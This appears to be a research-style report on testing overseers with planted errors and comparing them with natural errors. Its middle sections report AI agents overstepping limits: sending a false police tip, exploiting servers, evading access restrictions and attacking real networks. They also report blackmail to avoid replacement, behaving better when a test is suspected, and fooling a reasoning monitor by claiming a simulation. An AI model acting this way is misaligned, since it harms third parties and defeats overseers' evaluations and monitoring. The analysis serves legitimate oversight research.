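A study that plants errors in their natural proportions will contain too few severe errors to measure their miss rate precisely, and that is the most important rate. If Reviewer B's two misses in 20 came from such a study, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on severe errors would run from about 1% to 32%, and the yearly loss from them could be anywhere from about $2,500 to $63,000. Researchers can instead plant 200 severe errors and 200 minor ones, measure a miss rate for each, and weight the two rates by how often such errors occur at work. A random sample of ordinary use may contain no severe errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample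 of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing it.

For this to work, researchers have to define severity by harm, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* defines its three severity levels by how blatant an error is. Percentages that add up to more than 100 count as blatant even if they affect nothing else in the paper, and a reversed sign in a minor term counts as subtle even if it spoils a later calculation. Reviewers detect blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but that doesn't mean they are better at finding the harmful ones.

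The loss also depends on where the error happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database, and the founder found out only afterwards. With a recent backup, the same deletion might have taken an afternoon to fix. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, and the people who lost access had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up its agent, and that safety benchmarks for agents don't vary this setup.

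Their collection is better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often, because it contains only publicly reported incidents and the search missed some of them. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, though none needed a new category. This suggests that the search missed more than 200 relevant records in all.

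### What happens after an error gets through

A seeded-error study usually ends when the reviewer marks an item or passes it. Researchers have good reason to stop there, since a planted error that reached a patient or customer would do the harm that reviewers are supposed to prevent. As a result, most studies measure only detection, not escalation (whether a warning reaches somebody who can act on it), repair, or how long either takes.

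How quickly reviewers act on an error can matter as much as the miss rate. Suppose an agent starts sending 20 wrong invoices a day, and two reviewers both notice on the first day. A detection study would give them the same score. But one stops the agent immediately, after 20 wrong invoices, while the other raises the problem at a meeting a week later, after 160.

An incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how long the later steps can take. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated process in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude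 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets such tips. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police hadn't noticed anything until then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police department as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

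If researchers had run the same process on a closed copy of the website, they could have recorded the false tip and checked whether a monitor flagged it. But they couldn't have known that someone else's spam filter would stop the tip, that the company would take ten weeks to find it, or that the police would object to the delay even though no investigator had read the tip. In the formula for failures, the spam filter affects the share of missed errors that harm someone. One case isn't enough to estimate that share, and Anthropic can't count on the next website having a good filter.

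The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". This is the company's assessment of its own incidents, and it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because it covers only those the company had found.

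In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate is not a forecast for ordinary customers, because the model was trying to break into a network and the testers had turned off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to models on general release.

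Researchers can measure more of the response by letting a planted error continue in a simulated workplace. They might give participants a pretend bank, with customers who complain and a manager who takes time to reply, then record how long participants take to notice the error, stop the agent and correct the accounts. This would be a big improvement on a yes-or-no judgement, but the complaints would be scripted and the participants would know that nobody had really lost money.

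### How easily AI systems recognise tests

An AI system can also pick up clues that its situation isn't real. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI collected GPT-5.2's responses in conventional tests and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They gave the complete transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each category of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the ordinary conversations.

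Many of the clues in the detector's reasoning were obvious, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of its apparent mistakes on production conversations were reasonable, because the users were testing the model themselves or asking for help with school assignments.

The tests and the production conversations probably differed somewhat in subject matter. The conversations came from ChatGPT and didn't include traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, or from other companies' software, while several of the tests were coding tasks. The detector might therefore mistake a real request to fix a large program for a test because it differs from everyday chats. Williams and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show how often this would happen. But the detector also identified mathematics questions and other tests almost perfectly, so coding can't explain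 the whole gap.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. To measure the latter, Williams and colleagues had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning while it worked. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in a test for bad behaviour in 1.2% of samples from one group of such tests, 26.8% from another, and 0.018% from production. These figures may be too low, because the monitor could count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Asking the detector, by contrast, measures how many clues a transcript contains, whether or not the model used them.

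Suppose a model classified conversations as tests at the same rates as the detector, and behaved well only in those conversations. It would behave well in at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and could misbehave in almost 95% of production conversations. Nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-5.2 does this, but its test results could be this wrong if it did.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

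Evidence of changed behaviour has to come from other experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was in a test.

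The gap is very large, but the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached. In some runs, cautious reasoning might have made both suspicion and good behaviour more likely. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by changing what OpenAI's models wrote about being in a test, then letting them continue. The models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. This is better evidence that the belief itself affects behaviour.

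Suspecting scrutiny can have a modest effect on a model's behaviour. According to Upstox, an Indian stockbroker that publishes business news, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems with the model.

A model may also behave worse if it thinks its situation is artificial, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

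Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercises with different evidence. When it made it more obvious to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It continued much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. For Opus 4.7, its belief about permission seems to have mattered more than whether the target was real.

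Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the 30% rate doesn't measure what they would do on a real network. Making a test safe can therefore prevent researchers from studying how models act when the consequences are real.

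An AI overseer can adopt a system's mistaken belief that it is in a test. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, caught the attack. A seeded-error study of AI overseers should therefore include transcripts in which the system under review wrongly claims to be in a test.

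Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better than in deployment if it associates tests with having its conduct graded, and worse if it associates them with pretend targets. A correction that works for one test can therefore make another test's result less accurate.

### Making audits look more like deployment

Researchers can try to remove the clues. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, a tool that automates audits. An auditor model invents a scenario, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. A target model responds as it would to a real user.

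In their "critique refinement" method, the auditor drafts four versions of each message before sending one. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target criticises anything that looks artificial in each version, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the versions in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. A second method, for coding tasks, runs the target inside the software that customers use, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in deployment.

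To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real, to a copy of the target and asked which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The table shows how often the copy chose the audit.

| Target model | Ordinary audits | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audits | In customers' coding software |
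|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and in coding tasks they worked better together than either did alone. But the models still identified most of the audits. In the broader set of audits, the comparison used only 20 real transcripts, all from a public collection of chats. A long audit with many tool calls might stand out among these for reasons unrelated to its being a test. The same model also criticised the drafts, selected the best and judged the final result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model. This is less of a problem if the aim is to make audits harder for that particular model to detect.

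Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. A score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic action without being asked, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to ignore it and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never combined those three conditions. Sonnet 4.6 often refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits stated openly, but it went along with similar harm that was part of routine work.

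These changes can't be attributed to lower suspicion alone, because the requests had changed too. The revised audits also followed the researchers' original instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5. It took the audit's purpose into account in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Researchers who revise a planted error to make it look natural may likewise end up with a different error, so they need to check that it still tests what they intended.

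Longer audits with more branches, using the same amount of computing, uncovered more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. They may be the better choice for discovering what a model might do, while a team that wants to predict how often the model will do it has more reason to use the computing for realism.

### Hiding errors in live work

The main way to keep overseers from knowing when they are being tested is to plant errors in real work without revealing which items contain them. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, and airports do it every day.

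Many airport X-ray machines can add an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener raises an alarm, the machine shows that the threat was artificial and removes it so the screener can check the real bag. If the screener passes the bag, the machine reports the miss. Screeners know that artificial threats will appear but not when, and the tests continue throughout their careers, so being tested is part of the job being measured.

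Individual screeners are hard to score accurately. If a screener catches 80 of 100 projected threats, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, even before allowing for some threats being harder to see than others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining data over longer periods and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find. Screeners can memorise the images in a small library. They can also spot a badly inserted image, for instance if a knife seems to pass through a solid object.

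A projected gun tests only the person looking at the screen. To test the rest of a checkpoint, undercover staff carry dummy weapons through it. In 2015, ABC News reported that such teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The teams could exploit weaknesses anywhere in the process, including body searches, so this doesn't mean that X-ray screeners miss 96% of weapons. But it shows that an airport could score well on projected images and still let weapons through.

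Medical journals have tried hidden seeding too. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and the 221 who returned a report commented on an average of only two weaknesses.

The experiment also tested whether it mattered that reviewers knew they were in a study. Four of the five groups knew. The fifth received the paper in the usual way and didn't know, but otherwise had the same instructions as one of the other groups. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences in the number of weaknesses that the groups detected. With an average of 44 reports per group, they could have missed a small effect, but the reviewers who didn't know they were in a study also scored low.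 Reviewers in the aware groups didn't know where the weaknesses were, or that the number they found was the main result.

Software companies go further and let planted faults disrupt a live service. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix also practiced moving all its traffic out of a region. In September 2015, part of Amazon's cloud failed in one region, and Netflix reported only a brief disruption, which it credited to those drills. This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how it would have coped without the practice. Still, the method measures recovery and delay, which most seeded-error studies leave out. It is less informative about silent errors, because a server that shuts down is easy to notice.

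Planting a fault in a live service can hurt customers, so companies usually start with a small share of users and stop if the service gets worse. Secretly planting faults in work under review raises a different problem because the reviewers haven't agreed to it. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent proposed changes with hidden security flaws to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system. The researchers said they had stepped in before any flawed change became part of Linux. The university's ethics board had decided that the project didn't count as research on people.

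The maintainers disagreed strongly. In April 2021, one of the most senior maintainers banned contributions from the university, and volunteers checked hundreds of its earlier changes for other flaws. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The study may have kept the planted flaws out of Linux, but it took up the maintainers' time and made them less willing to trust contributors.

A company that wants to test the people who check its AI system can avoid most of this by asking for their consent in advance. It can tell them that some items each month will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. It should also say whether the results will affect anyone's pay or job, since that changes the consequences of missing an error. Someone outside the review team needs to keep a list of the planted errors and be able to stop the exercise in a real emergency.

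The company also needs to check that the planted items don't stand out. An edited document might have a strange timestamp, and a planted bug might come from an account that never writes code. One check is to show an outsider 100 pairs, each with a planted error and a natural one, and ask which is planted. If the outsider gets 80 right, the reviewers may be picking up the same clues. About 50 right is reassuring because it is no better than guessing, although reviewers who see planted errors for months have more chances to learn the signs.

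A planted error is easiest to remove safely before anything else has used it. The company can hold each planted item until the reviewer decides, then replace it with the correct version before passing it on. This becomes difficult when other AI agents read the same files, because one of them might copy a planted figure into another report within seconds. Labeling the figure would help the company trace the copies, but it would also give an AI overseer a clue that the figure was planted.

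Some actions can't be undone, such as paying a stranger or sending a message to the police. A company can still plant a bad request and see whether the overseer approves it, as long as it blocks the action whatever the overseer decides. Such a test can show how often the overseer would have let the action through, but not how long it would have taken anyone to find out.

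## Checking seeded errors against deployment logs

Published experiments show several ways seeded errors can differ from natural ones, but not whether a particular company's seeded errors match the mistakes its own system makes. The company can check this by collecting natural errors from its deployment log, describing both sets in the same terms and measuring the differences.

### Collecting and coding the errors

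Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' billing questions. Employees check the answers, and the company has planted errors to test the employees. Comparing the planted errors with the errors in the deployment logs takes six steps.

1. Define the deployment and the period, for example one version of the assistant, with unchanged instructions, during October. A log that mixes two versions gives a blend of errors that neither version makes.
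2. Draw a random sample of the log, say 1,000 of October's 50,000 answers. Answers that drew complaints are easier to collect, but they contain only errors that customers could recognise.
3. Have at least two judges look for errors independently. They shouldn't be the employees under test, and they need more time and information than those employees have, such as access to the customer's account.
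4. Code each error by type, severity, position, visibility and delay before discovery.
5. Code the seeded errors in the same way, preferably shuffled among the natural ones so that the coders don't know which are which.
6. Compare the two sets, first on each property and then by how often overseers detect them.

For example, the assistant might quote a fee that the company abolished last year. The coders would record the type as an outdated fact and the severity as the $40 that the customer overpaid. They would also record that the error came in the second of five replies, set off no warning, and went unnoticed for 19 days. Many errors in a random sample will have no discovery time to record because nobody noticed them before the judges did. The coders should record these as "undiscovered after 30 days", or however long the period was. If they leave them out, errors will seem to be discovered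 faster than they are.

If the judges find errors in 40 of the 1,000 answers, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 5.4%. That is a useful estimate of prevalence, but 40 errors are too few to compare types in detail, and finding 400 would take about 10,000 answers. The judges could find more errors with about the same amount of work by checking every answer that drew a complaint (say 500) and a random 1% of the rest, then counting each error in the second group 100 times. However, the few errors counted 100 times would make the estimated proportions less certain.

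People often disagree when they label errors. In *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students labelled bugs that programmers had reported while building AI agents. Their agreement was slight at first, but they discussed their disagreements after each batch and by the end scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can learn to label errors consistently, but a company can't assume that new labellers will. Long agent runs are even harder to label. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who labelled Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of AI agents, spent over 30 hours on fewer than 200 runs and disagreed more than half the time.

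The seeded errors need coding too, because a planted error doesn't always have its intended effect. In the experiment by De Rosa and colleagues, four of the faults planted from a fixed catalogue in one OpenStack service never activated. Coding them as silent errors because nothing visible happened would have made the seeded errors look harder to detect than they were.

### Measuring the differences

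Suppose the natural errors in the log fall into three types, and the company is considering two sets of seeded errors:

| Type of error | Natural errors | Seeded set A | Seeded set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 60% | 90% | 34% |
| Misread request | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| Missing condition | 10% | 0% | 33% |
| Total variation distance from the log | | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs. For set A, this is (30 + 20 + 10) / 2 = 30 percentage points, or 0.30. The company would have to replace 30 of every 100 seeds with seeds of another type to match the log. A distance of 0 means the proportions are identical, and 1 means the sets have no type in common.

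The two distances are similar, but the sets have different problems. Set B has full coverage because every natural error type appears among the seeds, but the frequencies are wrong. The company can correct for this afterwards by giving more weight to the miss rate for the common types. Weighting can't correct set A, which contains no missing-condition errors and so provides no miss rate for them. Coverage is therefore worth reporting separately. The types in set A account for 90% of the natural errors, and those in set B account for all of them.

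The distance depends on how finely the coders divide the errors. It is always 0 if there is only one category, and almost any two sets look far apart if there are hundreds of narrow ones, so the coders should fix the categories before they see the results. Small samples also inflate the distance. If five types of error are equally common, a random sample of ten errors will be an average of 0.24 from the true proportions. One way to judge a distance is to compare it with the distance between two natural samples, such as October's errors and November's. If the seeded errors are no further from October's errors than November's are, a closer match may not be worth much effort.

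For properties with an order, such as an error's position in a run, researchers can compare natural and seeded errors using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap, at any point in the run, between the share of natural errors and the share of seeded errors that have occurred so far. If 80% of natural errors but 50% of seeded ones occur in the first half of a run, and the gap is never wider, the distance is 0.30.

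Both measures cover only properties that somebody thought to code. To look for other differences, researchers can train a classifier (a program that sorts items into groups) on some of the errors, then test whether it can tell seeded errors from natural ones in the rest. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. High accuracy shows that the sets differ, but the difference may not matter, for example if the edited documents are slightly shorter. Low accuracy may mean that the sets are alike or only that the classifier is weak. People can do the sorting instead, and they are more likely than a classifier to notice what a human overseer would.

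None of these comparisons measures how hard the errors are to detect. Wu and colleagues planted errors that covered nearly all of their models' natural mistakes in multiplication, but the models still recognised far fewer of the natural mistakes than of the planted ones. To compare difficulty, researchers have to give the same overseers both kinds of error under the same conditions, as Mahmud did with hardware bugs, and compare the detection rates. A precise comparison takes many errors. If overseers find 30 of 40 seeded errors and 24 of 40 natural ones, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 6 points. The measured detection rate for natural errors will also tend to be too high, because the set leaves out errors that the judges missed.

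In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. The estimate of how many natural mistakes it missed depends on whether it finds them as often as planted ones. If it does, the 60 papers contain about 438 natural mistakes, and it missed about 175. If it finds only 40% of natural mistakes, the papers contain about 658, and it missed about 395. The researchers could narrow this range by having people search some of the papers without the checker's help, then counting how many of the mistakes those people found were also in the checker's reports.

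### A ranking that survived a complete mismatch

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) compared seeded faults with natural ones in databases. Their AI agents see a symptom, such as a revenue figure $3 million too low, and must trace it to its cause. Tracing a fault is a different skill from noticing that something is wrong, but it raises the same questions about seeding. Most of the faults are planted, for example by renaming a column or duplicating records. For the comparison, Kwok and colleagues also rebuilt ten real incidents from users' faulty database queries.

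The total variation distance between the seeded and natural sets was 1.0, the maximum, for types of fault and 0.67 for types of symptom. Almost all of the natural incidents were queries that ran without an error message but didn't calculate what the user wanted, and the seeded set contained no faults of that type. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for the number of links between the fault and its symptom was 0.63.

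The three models still ranked in the same order on both sets. Kwok and colleagues later expanded the natural set to 40 incidents and tested three newer models, and the order again matched across the two sets. The table gives the share of cases in which each model found the cause.

| Comparison | Model | Seeded faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
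| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Expanded, 40 incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree by chance one time in six. The models also differed widely in ability, which makes different tests more likely to rank them the same way. In a separate test on 43 cases, most of them in large business pipelines, GPT-5 mini found 9% of the causes and GPT-5 found 7%, a difference of about one case. The results therefore give some support to rankings of models that differ widely in ability, but little to rankings of models with similar ability.

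Success rates on the seeded cases did not reliably predict success rates on the natural incidents. DeepSeek's seeded rate would have predicted eight times as many successes on the natural incidents as it had, while GPT-5.6 Sol's would have predicted too few. No single correction factor could fix both predictions, because one was too high and the other too low. The expanded comparison isn't perfectly matched, since its seeded cases came from a wider range of databases than its natural ones, but the rates also changed in the first comparison, which used only one family of databases.

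### Seeded errors that look real

Two other projects planted errors in the work of multi-agent systems and checked whether the results looked like real failures. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model disrupt successful runs and kept those that then failed. This produced 9,533 runs containing 24,843 planted errors of 14 types, such as ignoring an assigned role or skipping a check. Other researchers had drawn up the list from more than 150 real failures, so the planted errors covered known problems well. But the types appear in near-equal numbers, each making up between 6% and 9% of the planted errors. That is sensible for training a model to recognise every type, though there is no reason to think that agents make all 14 mistakes about equally often.

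Kong and colleagues asked three experts to classify 100 of the seeded runs without seeing the intended labels. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85 and with the intended labels at an average of 0.81, so the planted errors were mostly of the intended type.

They then turned each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and checked whether seeded and real runs formed separate groups. The separation was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that the groups overlap. The average seeded run was 0.521 away from the average run in one collection of real failures and 0.398 away from the average run in the other. The two real collections were 0.490 apart, so the seeded runs don't look unusually far from real failures.

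But an embedding mostly reflects a text's subject and style. An error that consists only of changing a room's capacity from 60 to 90 in a log of several thousand words would hardly alter the embedding. Other results from the same project suggest that the seeded and real failures differed in difficulty. All eight large models that Kong and colleagues tested were better at naming the faulty agent in Who&When's real failures than in the seeded ones, but worse at naming the type of error. The planting may not explain all of these differences, because the tasks also differed and a language model had assigned the error types in Who&When.

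Training a model on seeded errors gives stronger evidence that they differ from real ones. Qwen2.5-14B originally scored 36 out of 100 for naming the faulty agent in seeded runs and 50 in real ones. After training on other seeded runs, it scored 77 on the seeded runs but only 51 on the real ones. With further training, its results kept improving on seeded runs but declined on real ones, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the model learning the style of the synthetic data. The seeded runs evidently had a recognisable style that the embeddings did not reveal.

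Yu and colleagues based their seeded errors more directly on real failures. They paired each successful run with the most similar failed run that a person had labelled. GPT-5 then worked out where a comparable mistake would fit in the successful run, and a model rewrote that step in the agent's own style. Four people spent a total of over 120 hours judging an equal mix of seeded and genuine failures. They took 47.1% of the seeded runs for genuine and recognised 42.3% of the genuine ones, so they were right slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues also report that 52.9% of the seeded runs fooled every labeller, which is impossible if the labellers took only 47.1% for genuine on average. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but none of them is evidence that the labellers could tell the two apart.

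Seeded and natural errors may not be equally hard to find, even if nobody can tell seeded runs from real ones. An invoice might have a total that doesn't match the items above it, or an exchange rate from the wrong day. Either could pass as a natural error, but a reviewer can find the first by adding up the column and can find the second only by looking up the rate. If the seeded errors were mostly wrong totals and the natural errors mostly wrong exchange rates, the study would underestimate how often reviewers miss natural errors.

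The labelling test also does not establish that each type of mistake is as common among the seeded errors as among real failures. Someone who judges one run at a time is unlikely to notice if a type of mistake behind 5% of real failures makes up 40% of the seeded errors.

Natural failures also vary widely in difficulty. When Yu and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find the step that caused each failure, its answer was within one step of the correct one in 8.6% of one group of Who&When runs and 42.9% of another. For seeded runs, the figure ranged from 6% to 64%, depending on the task and the model that had produced the runs. In both projects, the real failures came from agents working on benchmark tasks, not customers' requests. A company that wants seeded errors as hard to locate as its own system's errors still has to compare them with its own log.

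### What the log leaves out

Complaints, incident reports and lists of corrected bugs contain only errors that somebody noticed, a bias that also affected the natural bugs in the CriticGPT study. A random audit reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the judges miss errors too.

Some conversations never reach the judges because customers may have opted out of storage or a filter may have deleted sensitive messages. Judges can't tell from the conversations they can read how often the assistant goes wrong in the others. Suppose a company can't read 20% of its conversations and finds errors in 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 2% if the private conversations are no different, but 3.6% if the assistant goes wrong in 10% of them, perhaps because people ask harder questions about medical or legal bills.

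Records of an agent's actions can also be incomplete. Companies use several methods to prove that nobody has altered a log, but Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that an unaltered log can still lack entries, because an action the software never logged leaves no visible gap. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent could run a script containing many operations. It took 86% of its 1,283 actions this way, and the ordinary logs recorded each script as a single call. A judge who read only the list of calls would have had no separate entry for most of the agent's actions and would have struggled to code where in a script an error occurred.

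Logs also go out of date. When a company changes the model, instructions or tools, some errors disappear and new ones replace them, so seeds that matched October's errors may be a poor match by March. The company can audit a small new sample of logs after each major change and repeat the comparison if the types of error have shifted.

### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

If two groups look for errors separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors neither group found. Suppose users report 60 errors in October's answers, and an audit of the same answers finds 50, of which users had already reported 15. The users therefore caught 15 / 50 = 30% of the errors in the audit. If they caught 30% of all errors, their 60 reports imply a total of

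60 × 50 / 15 = 200.

Together the two groups found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different errors, so about 105 remain unknown. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in a second catch. It uses the same reasoning as the Mills estimate, with one group's findings in place of the planted errors. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues brought it to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as a separate catch.

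A variant called Chapman's formula corrects a bias in small samples. With n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap, the estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which gives 193 here. Allowing for chance, the range is about 130 to 260.

That range assumes the two searches are independent, meaning that a user's report of an error makes the audit neither more nor less likely to find it. In practice, users and auditors will probably both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there are 200 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Users find 50 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, and the audit finds 45 and 5. The totals are still 60 and 50, but the expected overlap is now 22.5 + 0.5 = 23, so the estimate falls to about 130 and misses about 70 errors, most of them subtle.

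Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the auditors skip most of the answers that users have already complained about, the overlap might be 5 instead of 15, which would raise the estimate to 600. Choosing the answers to audit at random keeps the auditors from favouring or avoiding reported errors, but they can still miss the same subtle errors as the users.

The company also has to recognise when two reports describe the same error. If it fails to match 5 of the 15 shared errors, the overlap drops to 10 and the estimate rises to 300. Ecologists have the same problem when a laboratory misreads an animal's DNA, which adds a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again and makes the population estimate too high. False matches lower the estimate.

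Theodoro tested how well the method counts actions missing from an agent's logs. In the main live experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while the relays that carried the log data shut down and restarted. Theodoro combined the logs with a record of the system's final state, such as its files and outgoing messages. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Since the relays went down together, the two remaining logs probably tended to lose the same actions.

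This suggests that a company counting errors would benefit from combining sources that fail for different reasons. For example, a monthly check of the accounts would add more to user reports than a second complaints form. But even an estimate from three sources can be wrong without any visible sign. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

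### When a sample contains no severe errors

If the judges check 10,000 random answers and find no severe error, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of answers, here 3 / 10,000, approximates this bound.

An assistant that gives a million answers a month could therefore make up to 300 severe errors a month and still be consistent with a clean sample. To lower the bound to one in a million, the judges would have to check about three million answers without finding a severe error.

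The calculation assumes that the judges would recognise every severe error. If they would recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The calculation also assumes that the answers fail independently of one another. If they come from 500 customers and a faulty setting would spoil every answer to an affected customer, the sample is closer to 500 observations than to 10,000, and the bound rises to about 0.6%.

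If a company finds no severe errors in a sample of its deployment logs, it can estimate an upper limit on how common they are, but it has no natural severe errors to compare with its seeded ones. It has to compare them with near misses or with failures that happened elsewhere.

### Public logs and incident collections

Researchers without access to a company's logs can use public collections, but none is a random sample of deployment. WildChat, a large set of ChatGPT conversations, shows what people ask, but researchers would have to find and classify the errors themselves. Who&When has labelled errors, but they come from benchmark tasks rather than deployment.

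*PyResBugs* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori, 2025) is a collection of 5,007 Python bugs that testing missed and that were found after release, each with its corrected version. The most common types are a missing parameter in a function call (10.8%), a missing "if" condition with the statements that depend on it (10.1%) and a wrong algorithm that needs large changes (7.9%). Someone who plants bugs in Python code could check whether the seeds cover these types. The percentages are less useful for estimating how often each type occurs in practice, because the collection combines 11 earlier datasets, deliberately adds some kinds of bug that are hard to find, and leaves out mistakes in configuration files.

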